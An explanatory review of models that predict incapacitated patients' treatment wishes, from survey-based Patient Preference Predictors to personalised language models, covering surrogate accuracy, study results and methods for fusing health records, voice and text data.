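# Combining health records, voice, facial expression and social media to predict a patient's wishes

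## What is a model of a patient's wishes, and why would anyone add more data to it?

A model of patient intent is a computer model that estimates which treatment a particular patient wants, or would have wanted, when the patient cannot say so. Early proposals relied on survey answers from similar people. Later ones would use the patient's own medical records, e-mails and social media posts, and might add recordings of voice and face. There are no reports of a hospital using a complete system of this kind. The work so far consists of a few prototypes, many studies of single kinds of data, and a long debate about ethics and law.

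*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) opens with the sort of case such a model is meant for. S, a married woman of 26, collapses and her heart stops. Doctors resuscitate her, but her brain has gone too long without oxygen. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, in which a patient may be awake at times but shows no sign of awareness, and she depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. Her doctors ask the family whether to continue them or withdraw them and let her die. S left no instructions, and her husband and her parents disagree strongly about what she would have wanted.

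S lacks decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a choice about one's own treatment. This is common. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lacked capacity when a key decision had to be made, and reviews that put the share among psychiatric inpatients at around 40 to 45%. Some patients lose capacity only temporarily, as with delirium.

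Funer and Hempeler also set out the usual order for deciding in such cases. Doctors and relatives first look for wishes the patient has already expressed, ideally in an advance directive, a document in which a person records treatment wishes or names a decision-maker before losing capacity. If they find nothing that fits, a surrogate, often a relative, decides for the patient using substituted judgment, which means trying to choose as the patient would have. If the patient never had capacity, or nobody knows anything about the patient's values, the surrogate uses the best interests standard and chooses what would benefit the patient most, judged by what a reasonable person would prefer in that position.

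The search for a directive fails for S. This often happens, because many people never write one and many directives are too vague for the decision at hand. That leaves substituted judgment, which *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits into a factual question (what would this patient have decided?) and a moral claim that this decision should be followed. A predictive model could help only with the factual question.

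### How often surrogates are right

Most of this research builds on the finding that surrogates correctly guess what a patient would want 68% of the time. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) calculated this figure from 19,526 paired answers, pooling 16 studies that covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The studies asked patients what they would want in hypothetical scenarios, 151 in all, and separately asked each surrogate to guess the patient's answers. In one scenario, reproduced in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007), the patient imagines being in a coma after a stroke, on a breathing machine, with little prospect of waking after a few months. The patient is asked whether the doctor should try to restart their heart if it stopped.

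Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's treatment preferences beforehand did not improve accuracy either.

Surrogates are right 68% of the time, and Earp and colleagues describe them as only slightly better than chance, which would get half of a set of yes-or-no questions right. Giving the majority's answer for everyone can also beat chance. Shalowitz and colleagues cite a national survey in which 75% of 1,311 adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, so a stranger who answered "no" for all of them would have been right 75% of the time. The 68% and 75% come from different questions, so they do not show that strangers predict better than spouses. Surrogates may also be less accurate in a real hospital than in the studies, because they have to reason under stress and grief.

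Shalowitz and colleagues did not know why surrogates so often predict patients' wishes wrongly. One plausible reason is that their predictions partly reflect what they would want for themselves. Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues examined this in a survey experiment published in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026), nearly 6,000 people each considered two vignettes about an unconscious 85-year-old hospitalised with a sudden, severe illness, one with dementia and one without. The researchers randomised other details, including whether the patient had an advance directive and which treatment was in question, such as a ventilator or a feeding tube.

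Respondents endorsed life-sustaining treatment in 39.8% of cases with normal cognition and 21.5% of cases with dementia. Even when a directive asked for the treatment, dementia lowered endorsement by 18.6 percentage points. Respondents who would want such treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it for the patient. In an earlier experiment, *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, Nicholas, Langa and colleagues also found that respondents were more likely to choose what matched their own preferences when the patient's wishes were unclear.

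These respondents were judging strangers from written vignettes that did not mention the odds of survival or how severe the dementia was. A daughter who has known her father for fifty years has more information. So the experiments suggest that people fill gaps in their knowledge with their own values, but do not show how large those gaps are in real families. *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients* compares the priorities of 218 patients with those of family members. Prolonging life was a priority for 51.5% of the relatives and 37.2% of the patients, whereas independence in daily activities mattered to 65.1% of the relatives and 88.1% of the patients. Relatives who relied on their own priorities when deciding for a patient would therefore tend to err towards longer treatment.

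Deciding for a patient can also distress the surrogate. A 2011 review by David Wendler and Annette Rid, described in HealthDay's *Proxy decision makers may have lasting emotional burden*, covered 2,854 surrogates and found that they often suffer emotional effects for months and sometimes for years. From the start, prediction has been meant to relieve surrogates as well as to improve accuracy.

### From people like the patient to the patient herself

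In 2007 Shalowitz and colleagues tested a simple rule for predicting a patient's wishes from majority opinion, based on public surveys. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise predicts that the patient would decline. They applied it to the scenarios from the earlier studies that gave enough detail. The rule used no fact about the patient except the prognosis, yet it matched patients' answers in 78.5% of cases, while surrogates who knew the patient personally matched them in 78.4% on the same scenarios. Both scores are well above 68%, probably because the usable scenarios were the easier ones, about familiar matters such as coma and resuscitation.

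Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, developed the idea into the Patient Preference Predictor (PPP), a proposed model that predicts a patient's wishes from the known preferences of similar people. Researchers would ask a representative sample of adults 110 to 130 questions. About 83 would cover the respondent's age, education, religion, mood, political views, attitudes to death and experience of hospitals. The rest would ask about goals of care and treatment during incapacity. Statisticians would then work out which characteristics are associated with which wishes, and doctors would enter their patient's characteristics. The worked example is a 57-year-old woman with a college education who is unconscious after a head injury and whose chance of reasoning, remembering and communicating again is below 1%.

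Much of the 2014 paper is about how to ask people about treatment, which matters for every later model too. Some existing questionnaires ask, for instance, whether a person with Alzheimer's disease would want gallbladder surgery. Rid and Wendler think we learn little from the answers, because the question leaves out how burdensome the surgery would be and what would come after it. They would describe each option by its burden, the state of health it leads to, how likely that state is and how long it would last. They would also specify how impaired the patient's mind already was. They would use the PPP only when it is unclear both what the patient would want and which treatment is medically best, and the surrogate and clinicians would consider its prediction in their discussion.

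An unconscious patient cannot report her attitude to death as a survey respondent can. At the bedside, the PPP would have to use whatever information the chart and the relatives can supply, so it would rely more on age, sex and schooling.

Critics objected to this reliance on groups. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, supposes that 90% of unmarried 34-year-old men with a college degree prefer one treatment to another. A PPP would then predict, with 90% confidence, that a particular man of that description prefers it. Sharadin compares this with a puzzle from legal scholarship: a blue bus hits a car, and one company operates 99% of the blue buses in the city. Nearly all American courts would decline to hold the company liable on that figure alone. They would want some evidence about this accident, such as a witness who saw the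 company's bus. Sharadin argues that anyone who shares the courts' unease should also feel it about the PPP, but he leaves open that the unease may be misplaced in both settings.

There are really two complaints here. The patient may simply be one of the 10%, which is a complaint about accuracy. But even a very accurate prediction would rest on nothing that this patient ever thought, said or did. A bigger and better survey shrinks the problem of accuracy and leaves the complaint about the evidence where it was. (Whether any prediction, even a correct one, respects a patient's autonomy is a further dispute.)

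Earp and colleagues proposed the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor (P4) in 2024 to address both complaints. The P4 would be a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Engineers would fine-tune it on one person by continuing its training on text by or about that person, so that its output shifts towards what the person tends to say. Doctors and relatives could then ask it about the patient's current situation. For S, it might give a high probability that she would want artificial nutrition to continue, even if most women of her age would not. Earp and colleagues also want it to estimate how sure the patient would be, and how the patient would want others to reach the decision, for example how much to involve the family.

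They list five versions of the P4, which differ in what goes in:

- writing by the patient, such as e-mails, blog posts and social media posts, possibly with treatment decisions from health records, Facebook "likes" and transcripts of conversations with doctors
- the patient's own answers, given while competent, to questions about hypothetical treatments
- choices in specially designed experiments, perhaps in the form of a phone game, in which the patient trades one thing off against another and so reveals values that are hard to put into words
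- answers from relatives and others close to the patient, most likely collected after the patient has lost capacity
- any of the above, on top of a base model trained on population data such as the survey for a PPP

Purchasing and browsing histories are also possible sources. Earp and colleagues would use as much of this material as is safe and ethical to gather, and would let patients exclude what they no longer stand by, such as posts from more than a decade ago. Engineers could give medical material more influence by training the model on it more times than on, say, a shopping history.

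Sharadin (2019) pointed out in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions* that somebody has to choose which inputs a preference predictor uses and how to weigh them, and that more than one choice may be reasonable. Two defensible versions of the P4 could then make different predictions about S, which would do little to settle the argument between her husband and her parents.

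A model fine-tuned on a patient's personal data still draws on what it learned from other people's writing. Two critics, Starke and Jox, warn that even a fine-tuned model may fall back on the view most common in its original training text, which may be the opposite of the patient's. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply that this depends on how engineers fine-tune the model, and that only tests can show whether it happens. When they wrote, in April 2026, they had not completed a detailed prototype of the P4, although Starke and others had built a related one with different machine-learning methods.

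### What text leaves out

The 2024 P4 was a text model, and even a conversation with a doctor would have gone into it as a transcript. Rzepiński and colleagues, among the critics Earp and colleagues answer in 2026, called this reliance on words an oversimplification, because people also convey their preferences through gestures and facial expressions. For example, the transcript will be the same whether a patient agrees to an operation with relief or with resignation.

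Earp and colleagues accept the point. They note that current language models can take in video and sound as well as text, so engineers could fine-tune a P4 on those too. But that doesn't show that a person's face or tone of voice carries any information about, for instance, a wish to refuse a ventilator, or that a model would interpret it correctly.

A data stream is one kind of input, such as health records, voice recordings, facial video or social media posts. Fusion means combining several streams into one prediction, and fidelity is how closely a prediction matches what the patient wants or would have wanted. The case for fusion rests on the hypothesis that more detailed personal data raises fidelity, a version of which Earp and colleagues argue for in 2026. Basic demographic data may already be enough to match the accuracy of human surrogates, so they suggest that a model fine-tuned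 on the individual should do better, possibly by a significant margin.

The surrogate studies give some reason to doubt this. A husband has had years of exposure to his wife's voice, face, habits and opinions, much of which no archive ever captured, yet surrogates like him still get about a third of the answers wrong. If knowing someone closely were enough, they should do better. Defenders of the P4 can reply that relatives forget and mix in their own wishes, whereas a model could draw on far more information than any one person remembers. That reply seems fair, but the hypothesis is still demanding, because the data must contain information about treatment wishes and the model must extract it better than a spouse does.

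Some patients may never have formed an opinion for a model to find, however much data it has. In *Older patients and intensive care*, a survey of older patients with enough cognitive function to answer, 35.7% had never thought about life-sustaining measures, and 73.1% preferred to leave the decision to someone else. About half accepted some of the five measures listed and declined others, so a general attitude to "treatment" would not have predicted their answers. When a patient has no opinion, their e-mail may still contain values from which someone could infer one, but that is a different kind of prediction from finding an opinion the patient already held.

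### Four things a model might predict

"What the patient wants" can mean at least four things, and a type of data that helps predict one of them may be useless for predicting another.

A model might predict a past stated choice, meaning what the patient said, or would have said if asked, before losing capacity. Researchers can check such predictions by asking competent people about hypothetical scenarios and comparing their answers with the model's. The 68% and 78.5% figures measure this kind of accuracy. If the patient has stated a choice that covers the situation, there is nothing left to predict. Funer and Hempeler, following Buchanan and Brock, add that an advance directive is more than evidence of a preference because the person makes a decision by writing it, whereas even an accurate prediction is not anyone's decision.

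Substituted judgment, as it is usually worded, means making the choice the patient would make in the present circumstances if they regained capacity long enough to decide. This choice can differ from anything the patient said earlier, since people do not always choose in a real illness what they chose in an imagined one. A prediction of it also cannot be checked with certainty. A patient who dies cannot confirm the prediction, and Earp and colleagues point out that illness may change a patient who recovers so much that their later answer is doubtful evidence of what they would have said earlier.

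Another possible target is the choice that best fits the patient's values. Schwan, another of the P4's commentators, asked whether the model should aim at this or at the choice the person would in fact make, and in 2026 Earp and colleagues favoured values. Their example is a patient who always refused intravenous medication because of a morbid fear of needles. They do not think that the fear alone is a reason to withhold the medication once the patient has lost capacity. This answer is attractive, but it makes the model harder to build. A health record may list a patient's refusals without showing which came from fear and which from conviction. Someone has to sort them, and that person partly decides what the patient's values were. The answer also fits poorly with the description of the P4 as a "digital psychological twin", which Earp and colleagues use in both papers, because a true twin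 would share the patient's fear of needles.

Another target is what the patient expresses now. People who have lost capacity can often still express themselves. A woman with dementia may push the spoon away, and a man in a delirium may say no. Earp and colleagues hold that one should look into such attitudes where the patient can express them, because they may be clues to earlier preferences and may deserve consideration in their own right. Bedside recordings of voice and facial expression are the most direct evidence of these attitudes, and ten-year-old e-mails are hardly relevant. But S shows no sign of awareness, so a camera at her bedside would record little that bears on the feeding tube, and any evidence of her wishes has to come from before she collapsed.

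## How well can wishes be predicted without voice, face or social media?

Adding a camera, a microphone or a patient's private messages makes sense only if it produces better predictions than simpler data does. Researchers have already made predictions from questionnaires, facts that a hospital would normally hold, people's answers to practice questions and long interviews. Their results are hard to compare because the research groups predicted different things and measured accuracy in different ways.

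### How researchers check a prediction

Researchers usually test a model the way they test surrogates, by counting how often it correctly predicts what competent people say they would want in an imagined situation. The patients who most need a model of patient intent cannot take part in such a test. Shalowitz and colleagues explain that researchers use hypothetical scenarios because nobody can find out what an incapacitated patient wants at that moment. We therefore have no answer from S to compare with a prediction. Even if a model did well on healthy volunteers who imagine being in a coma, we still would not know how accurate it is for people who are in one.

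Asking patients who recover whether a prediction was right gives a biased measure of its accuracy. It leaves out the patients who died, who probably include many for whom intensive treatment was a mistake. Knowing the outcome can also change a survivor's answer. A man who leaves hospital after three weeks on a ventilator has good reason to say that he wanted the treatment, even if he would have refused it beforehand, knowing only the odds.

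The decision also affects which patients can be interviewed afterwards. If doctors withhold a ventilator because a model wrongly predicted refusal, a patient who wanted treatment will usually die, and nobody will discover the error. If they use the ventilator because the model wrongly predicted consent, some patients will survive and be able to say they didn't want it. Follow-up interviews would therefore reveal wrong predictions of consent far more often than wrong predictions of refusal.

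Hospital files do not solve the problem either. In BMJ's *Up close and personal* (2021), a group that wanted to build a "smart resuscitation decision assistant" describes getting stuck on what it should predict. The candidates included the patient's code status (the chart instruction on whether to attempt resuscitation), the code status the patient would have wanted, the one that doctor and patient would probably agree on after a discussion, the chance that staff would attempt resuscitation, and the code status that would be best for the patient given the likely outcomes.

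Hospital records show a patient's code status and whether staff attempted resuscitation. But a code status may reflect a doctor's opinion or a hurried conversation, so a model trained on it could predict the hospital's habits very accurately and still be bad at predicting what patients want. Researchers therefore keep asking competent people what they would want in imagined situations, which at least gets an answer from the person whose wishes are being predicted.

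An accuracy figure from such a test means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of predicting the same answer for everybody. If 65 people in 100 want resuscitation, always predicting "yes" is right for those 65 and wrong for the 35 who would refuse. A personal predictor is useful mainly for those 35, and a score only slightly above 65% suggests that it has identified few of them.

### A single question about resuscitation

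In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) built what they describe as the first patient preference predictor (PPP) to use machine learning. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe to predict only whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped.

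Researchers trained three models, each for a different situation. A simple model used only demographic data, a clinical model used data that an electronic health record would probably contain, and a personalised model used richer information about the individual's preferences. The researchers used fivefold cross-validation to avoid testing a model on the same people it was trained on. They divided the participants into five groups, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test group.

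Average accuracy was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. All three models predicted the participants' answers better than the participants' partners did. Starke and colleagues add that the models did at least as well as surrogates in earlier research.

A separate analysis of the same Swiss survey gives a rough idea of how much of the 70.6% comes from knowing anything about the person. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) found that 65.2% of 1,469 older adults wanted to be resuscitated, so always predicting "yes" would have been right for that share of the group. The two samples are not identical, so the share among the 1,811 may differ slightly. If it is similar, the best of the three models gained only five or six percentage points over a rule that ignores the patient.

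The large amount of added information improved accuracy only slightly. The design is well suited to judging added data because the people and the question stay the same while the input gets richer, and the result gives little reason to expect accuracy to climb steeply. Better inputs might still help. The personalised model learned from answers to survey questions that were not written for predicting resuscitation wishes. An e-mail in which a woman describes her mother's last weeks in intensive care might improve a prediction more than a dozen such answers.

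A correct prediction about CPR also may not apply to other treatments. Some older adults in Switzerland want CPR but reject mechanical ventilation, although a patient may well need a ventilator after CPR. A doctor who knew only that such a patient wanted CPR could easily assume, wrongly, that they would also accept a ventilator in the following week.

### Learning from the patient's own choices

In August 2026, Thiha and colleagues reported a much higher score from a much smaller test, with 12 pairs of patients and surrogates. Their model predicted 81.7% of the patients' answers correctly, while surrogates predicted 55.0% alone and 61.7% with the model's help. Including information from the patients' choices in scenarios and their own written words raised the model's accuracy by 15 percentage points.

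These percentages are consistent with 60 predictions, five for each pair, of which the model got 49 right, the surrogates alone 33 and the surrogates with help 37. If so, the 15 points from scenario choices and free text amount to nine answers, and showing surrogates the prediction added four.

If the 60 answers were independent, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 89%, and that of the unaided surrogates from about 42% to 67%. The real uncertainty is larger because each patient gave five answers, which are related. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the model and the surrogates, but two or three unusual pairs could shift any of these figures by several points. The surrogates also did noticeably worse than the 68% in the pooled research, which may mean that these questions were hard or that these pairs knew each other less well than most.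 I would not use 81.7% as the benchmark for new data streams until someone repeats the test with a few hundred pairs.

Aided surrogates would have scored 81.7% if they had repeated the model's prediction every time. They scored 20 points lower, so they must often have kept their own view when the model disagreed.

In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues described three ways to use a prediction of a patient's wishes: it could inform the surrogate, it could replace the surrogate, or people could state in an advance directive which of the two they want. Most later proposals have chosen the first. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, a study of people with experience of deciding for someone else, participants generally liked the idea but wanted to decide how the predictions were used. If surrogates keep the final say, what matters for the patient is how accurate the surrogate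 is after seeing the prediction. A new data stream could then raise the model's score by ten points and change very few decisions.

Surrogates may be right to resist the model. A daughter may know about a conversation last month that is missing from the model's data. Researchers need to find out whether surrogates overrule the model mostly when it is wrong, and a dozen pairs are too few to show this.

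Several proposals, including one version of the P4, would have patients make practice choices while they still have capacity. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (*Value in Health*, 2026), Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues examined how many such choices a model would need. They used a discrete choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between two options that differ in several respects, and the pattern of choices reveals what matters most to them. The options were treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost to the patient.

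The researchers generated 50 synthetic patients from the real answers of people with a history of cancer. Each patient had made 48 choices between two treatments. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, received 28 of these choices as samples and predicted the other 20. It got 70.5% right when every patient had the same sample questions, and 69.9%, with more variation, when the researchers picked them at random. With only five sample questions it scored 53%, barely better than chance. With ten it scored 64%, and adding more made little difference. It was more accurate when the two treatments differed greatly.

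Cheng and colleagues call this level of accuracy comparable to that of surrogates. The figures are close, but the tasks were very different. A surrogate in the older studies had to guess whether a spouse would want CPR in a coma, usually without having seen the spouse answer 28 similar questions. A synthetic patient is also probably more consistent than a real one, who may get tired, misread a question or change their mind halfway through. The experiment is better evidence about the language model than about patients. It shows that a model can infer someone's trade-offs from a modest number of relevant choices, and that more choices of the same kind soon stop helping.

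A predictor should also flag uncertain predictions so that doctors and relatives know when to ignore them. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), a conference abstract on the same kind of task in urinary or kidney disease, reports that GPT-4's ratings of its own confidence averaged 75.6 after a single sample choice and around 79 after three or five. The patients and questions differed from those of Cheng and colleagues, so the two studies' figures cannot be compared directly. Still, that much confidence about a stranger seems hard to justify after one choice. In early runs, GPT-4 also predicted answers to the wrong questions until the researchers rewrote their instructions.

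Someone who answers ten or more detailed questions about treatment is already well on the way to writing an advance directive, but the people for whom doctors most need a prediction have mostly never done anything like that. S is unlikely to have completed a choice experiment at 26, so the relevant baseline for her is closer to what Starke and colleagues achieved with ordinary data.

### Copying a whole person

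Knowing much more about a person might improve predictions of their wishes, even if none of the information concerns medicine. Ferrario (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, describes a "race for Px", in which researchers propose ever more personalised predictors on the assumption that more data will make them more accurate. The best tests of this assumption come from social science, where several groups have tried to build language models that answer surveys as particular people would.

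Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, simulated 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked to each person for two hours about their life story and views on society. The researchers then gave a language model the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to imitate that person. The participants and their simulations answered the same questions, including 177 from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. Two weeks later, the participants answered them again.

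The headline result, that the simulations were 85% accurate, can't be compared directly with the surrogates' 68%, because only the 85% is adjusted for how consistently people answer. The simulations matched 68.85% of the participants' answers. When the participants repeated the survey, they matched only 81.25% of their own earlier answers, and Park and colleagues divided the first number by the second to get 0.85. The adjustment is reasonable, since nobody can expect a model to be more consistent than the person it imitates.

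The raw 68.85% is not comparable either, although it looks almost identical. The survey questions had 3.7 possible answers on average, so random guessing would get about 27% right, compared with 50% on a yes-or-no question about a ventilator.

In a revised version of their paper, Park and colleagues report that simulations given rich personal material had a raw accuracy of 72.8%, while the participants' own consistency was 79.5%. Simulations given only demographic facts scored 60.4%, and always giving the most common answer scored 59.3%. Demographic facts added about one percentage point, and rich personal material added about twelve more. This is the best available evidence that detailed personal data can make predictions more individual, and it should give supporters of the P4 some comfort.

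In the first version of the paper, deleting a random 80% of each interview transcript lowered the adjusted accuracy only from 0.85 to 0.79. When the researchers had a language model reduce the interviews to bullet points, which kept the facts but removed the person's own way of speaking, the accuracy was 0.83. So the content of the transcripts mattered much more than their style, though the model never received the sound of the voice. In games where participants divided real money or decided whether to trust a stranger, simulations based on interviews made errors about as large as those based on demographics alone. Choices with something at stake may be harder to predict from a life story than opinions are.

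Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found much less encouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Their "digital twins" were language models, each given one person's answers to more than 500 questions on demographics, personality, mental abilities, economic preferences and other matters. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects including privacy, luxury goods and hiring algorithms, and compared them with their twins on 164 outcomes.

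The researchers scored accuracy by how far the twin's answer was from the person's, relative to the length of the scale. If a person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the twin scored 0.833. Near misses score high, and even random answers score 0.629. The researchers also calculated a correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers.

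| What the model had about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The model was not significantly more accurate with hundreds of personal answers than with 14 demographic facts, and it was only slightly more accurate than with no information. The correlations were somewhat more encouraging. The full set of answers helped the model distinguish between people, but the correlation was still weak, at 0.197.

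The correlation is arguably the more important column for predicting a patient's wishes. Suppose nearly everyone would accept antibiotics for a curable pneumonia and few people would want a ventilator in a permanent coma. A model that had learned only this would follow any patient's answers quite well from one question to the next, but it could not distinguish one patient from another. Peng and colleagues point out that the higher correlations in the interview study come from comparing answers across questions for each person, whereas they compared answers across people for each question, which is a harder test. S's husband and parents don't need a model to know what most people want, because their disagreement is about whether she was different.

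Two hours of interview may have helped so much more than 500 answers because interviews let people dwell on what they find important. Park and colleagues found some support for this. Their simulations built from a person's survey and game responses, leaving out the category under test, reached an adjusted accuracy of 0.76 on the General Social Survey, well below the 0.85 from interviews. Peng and colleagues suspect instead that the earlier test was too easy. Its questions and experiments were well known, so the language model may have been trained on them, and it is unclear how much the interviews had already covered the survey's questions.

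I suspect that both are partly right, and that the relevance of the data matters more than the amount. Hundreds of answers about personality and prices did little to improve predictions on unrelated subjects, whereas ten choices about survival and cost were enough to be useful for predicting other such choices. Neither the interviews nor the twins concerned end-of-life treatment, so this is an extrapolation. If it holds, the valuable part of ten years of a patient's messages would be the handful in which she talked about illness, dependence or death, and the rest might add very little.

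### Wishes that change

A model that exactly reproduced what patients once said would still become less accurate as they changed their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only about 70% of patients' preferences for end-of-life care were stable over time. At that rate, the model would be wrong about nearly a third of patients by the time they collapsed. Researchers usually miss these errors because they compare a prediction with an answer from about the same time. The error rate must depend on how many years have passed and on what counts as a change, so 70% is not a fixed limit on accuracy.

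People's preferences can shift within a single session as they think further, even though they have not become ill or grown older. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained a prototype AI agent to make decisions about their future care. They set out their preferences, then worked through five scenarios and could change those preferences between scenarios. Nine of the 15 changed at least one. Their lifestyle preferences stayed the same, while their goals of care and their views on how much pain or cost was acceptable changed more. After the fourth scenario, one participant lowered their ratings for acceptable pain and cost from 5 to 1, explaining that CPR would be a "burdensome life-prolonging measure".

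Some wishes change because people learn the facts. Meier and colleagues found that older Swiss adults who overestimated the chance of surviving CPR were more likely to want it. That alone does not show which came first, since people who want CPR may prefer to believe that it works. But in Becker's *A randomized trial of shared decision-making in code status discussions*, patients whose doctors discussed the expected outcomes with them were 1.37 times as likely to choose not to be resuscitated as patients who received usual care. The outcomes are often poor. Becker's co-authors, Amacher, Vincent and colleagues, put survival to discharge after a cardiac arrest in hospital below 20%.

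This is a problem for any predictor trained on surveys. Some of the people who answered "yes" to CPR would have answered "no" after a proper conversation with a doctor. A model that predicts their "yes" is scored as accurate, but at the bedside it would reproduce a misunderstanding. More personal data would not help and might make this worse, because the model would get better at predicting the uninformed answer. The remedy is to inform people before collecting the answers that the model has to match. That makes data collection slower and more expensive, and rules out much of the existing survey material.

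Truog and Morrison raise the related objection that what a patient would want usually depends on the circumstances. Someone may accept a ventilator for three days to get over pneumonia but refuse it if they would probably need it permanently. The participant who turned against CPR similarly said that "minute nuances" in the scenarios could change the choice in a way that a multiple-choice form would not reveal.

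Language models can take in a full description of the situation, which is an advantage over the one-question predictor of Starke and colleagues. But the model would have to predict correctly how this patient's wishes vary with the prognosis, and researchers would have to test it on many versions of each scenario to see whether it does. Since the simple rule of Shalowitz and colleagues matched relatives' accuracy from the prognosis alone, a careful description of the prognosis may improve a prediction more than another source of personal data would.

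## How are several kinds of data combined into one prediction?

A model that uses a hospital chart, a voice recording and ten years of messages needs a way to merge these very different kinds of data. Engineers have developed many of the methods in intensive care and cancer medicine, where they combine records, scans and notes to predict death or deterioration. The same methods should apply to predicting a patient's wishes, but their success rates may differ.

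### From raw data to a probability

Engineers collect the data, align it in time, turn each data stream into numbers, and combine the numbers. The model then outputs a probability.

Aligning data by time lets a model use which events happened together and which came first. *DT-ICU* (Guo, 2026) sorted medications, procedures, urine output and bedside measurements from 94,458 intensive care stays into one-hour bins. *Prospective evaluation of multimodal respiratory failure prediction* (Lu and Nemati, 2026) paired each hour of a patient's record with the most recent chest X-ray available at that hour. Data for predicting treatment wishes would be aligned over years. For example, a patient's message about their mother's death in intensive care would be more informative if the aligned records showed that the patient had just received the same diagnosis as their mother.

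Careful alignment also keeps the answer out of the model's input. If researchers test a model against what a patient told an interviewer in June, but the chart they give it includes a do-not-resuscitate order from July, the model can take the answer from the order. This mistake is easy to make. Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, could not guarantee that all their ready-made hospital data came from before the moment of prediction, so they treat that part of their work as a benchmark rather than a trial of real use.

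Next, a program called an encoder turns each stream into a vector, or list of numbers. In the hospital data that Palo and colleagues used, 2,304 numbers represented the clinical text and 2,084 represented the chest X-rays. For a voice recording, the numbers might capture pitch and pauses. Later steps can't use information that the encoder drops. For example, an encoder built to recognise emotion may keep the patient's mood but drop what they said.

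### Early, intermediate and late fusion

The methods differ mainly in the stage at which they combine the data streams. In this section, *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ are the streams and *p* is the predicted probability.

Early fusion joins everything into one long vector and trains a single model *f* on it:

*p* = *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

*Computed tomography and magnetic resonance imaging radiomics for predicting non-complete response* describes combining features from clinical data and two kinds of scan into one vector, from which an algorithm selects the useful ones. A model trained this way can learn how one kind of data affects the meaning of another. For example, it can learn that a refusal in the chart is weaker evidence of a patient's wishes when the patient's messages from the same week express a strong fear of needles. But a long vector requires many training examples, and it is incomplete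 when one kind of data is missing.

Late fusion trains a separate model on each stream and then averages their predictions, with weights *w* that add up to 1:

*p* = *w*₁*f*₁(*x*₁) + *w*₂*f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

The simplest method to build trains a separate model on each kind of data and averages their predictions. If one kind of data is missing, engineers can average the remaining predictions. The method also suits predicting wishes because researchers can train each model on different people. They may find thousands of people with health records and survey answers, but only a few hundred who would also record their voices.

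Intermediate fusion first encodes each stream separately, with encoders *e*, and then trains a joint model *g* on the results:

*p* = *g*(*e*₁(*x*₁), *e*₂(*x*₂), …, *e*ₙ(*x*ₙ))

Lu and Nemati added a gate that decides, for each patient, how much the X-ray should count. If *h*₁ is the encoded record and *h*₂ the encoded X-ray, the model uses

*h* = (1 − *a*)*h*₁ + *a* *h*₂

where *a* lies between 0 and 1 and the model calculates it from both streams. At *a* = 0.2 the prediction rests mostly on the record.

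None of the three kinds of fusion is best for every task. Researchers often compare them by AUROC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Palo and colleagues predicted death within 48 hours and got 0.860 from early fusion and 0.830 from late averaging. But in *Advanced Multimodal AI for Predicting Long-Term Functional Outcomes After Ischemic Stroke*, late fusion scored higher than intermediate fusion in predicting disability at discharge, at 0.848 versus 0.830. For survival with lung cancer, *Handling missing modalities in multimodal survival prediction for non-small cell lung cancer* reports 74.4 for intermediate, 73.3 for early and 71.5 for late fusion on a similar scale that runs to 100. Those scores varied by four or five points between test runs,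 so the order could easily be due to chance.

### Three ways to personalise a language model

A P4 would do its combining inside a language model. There are three main ways to get a patient's data into one.

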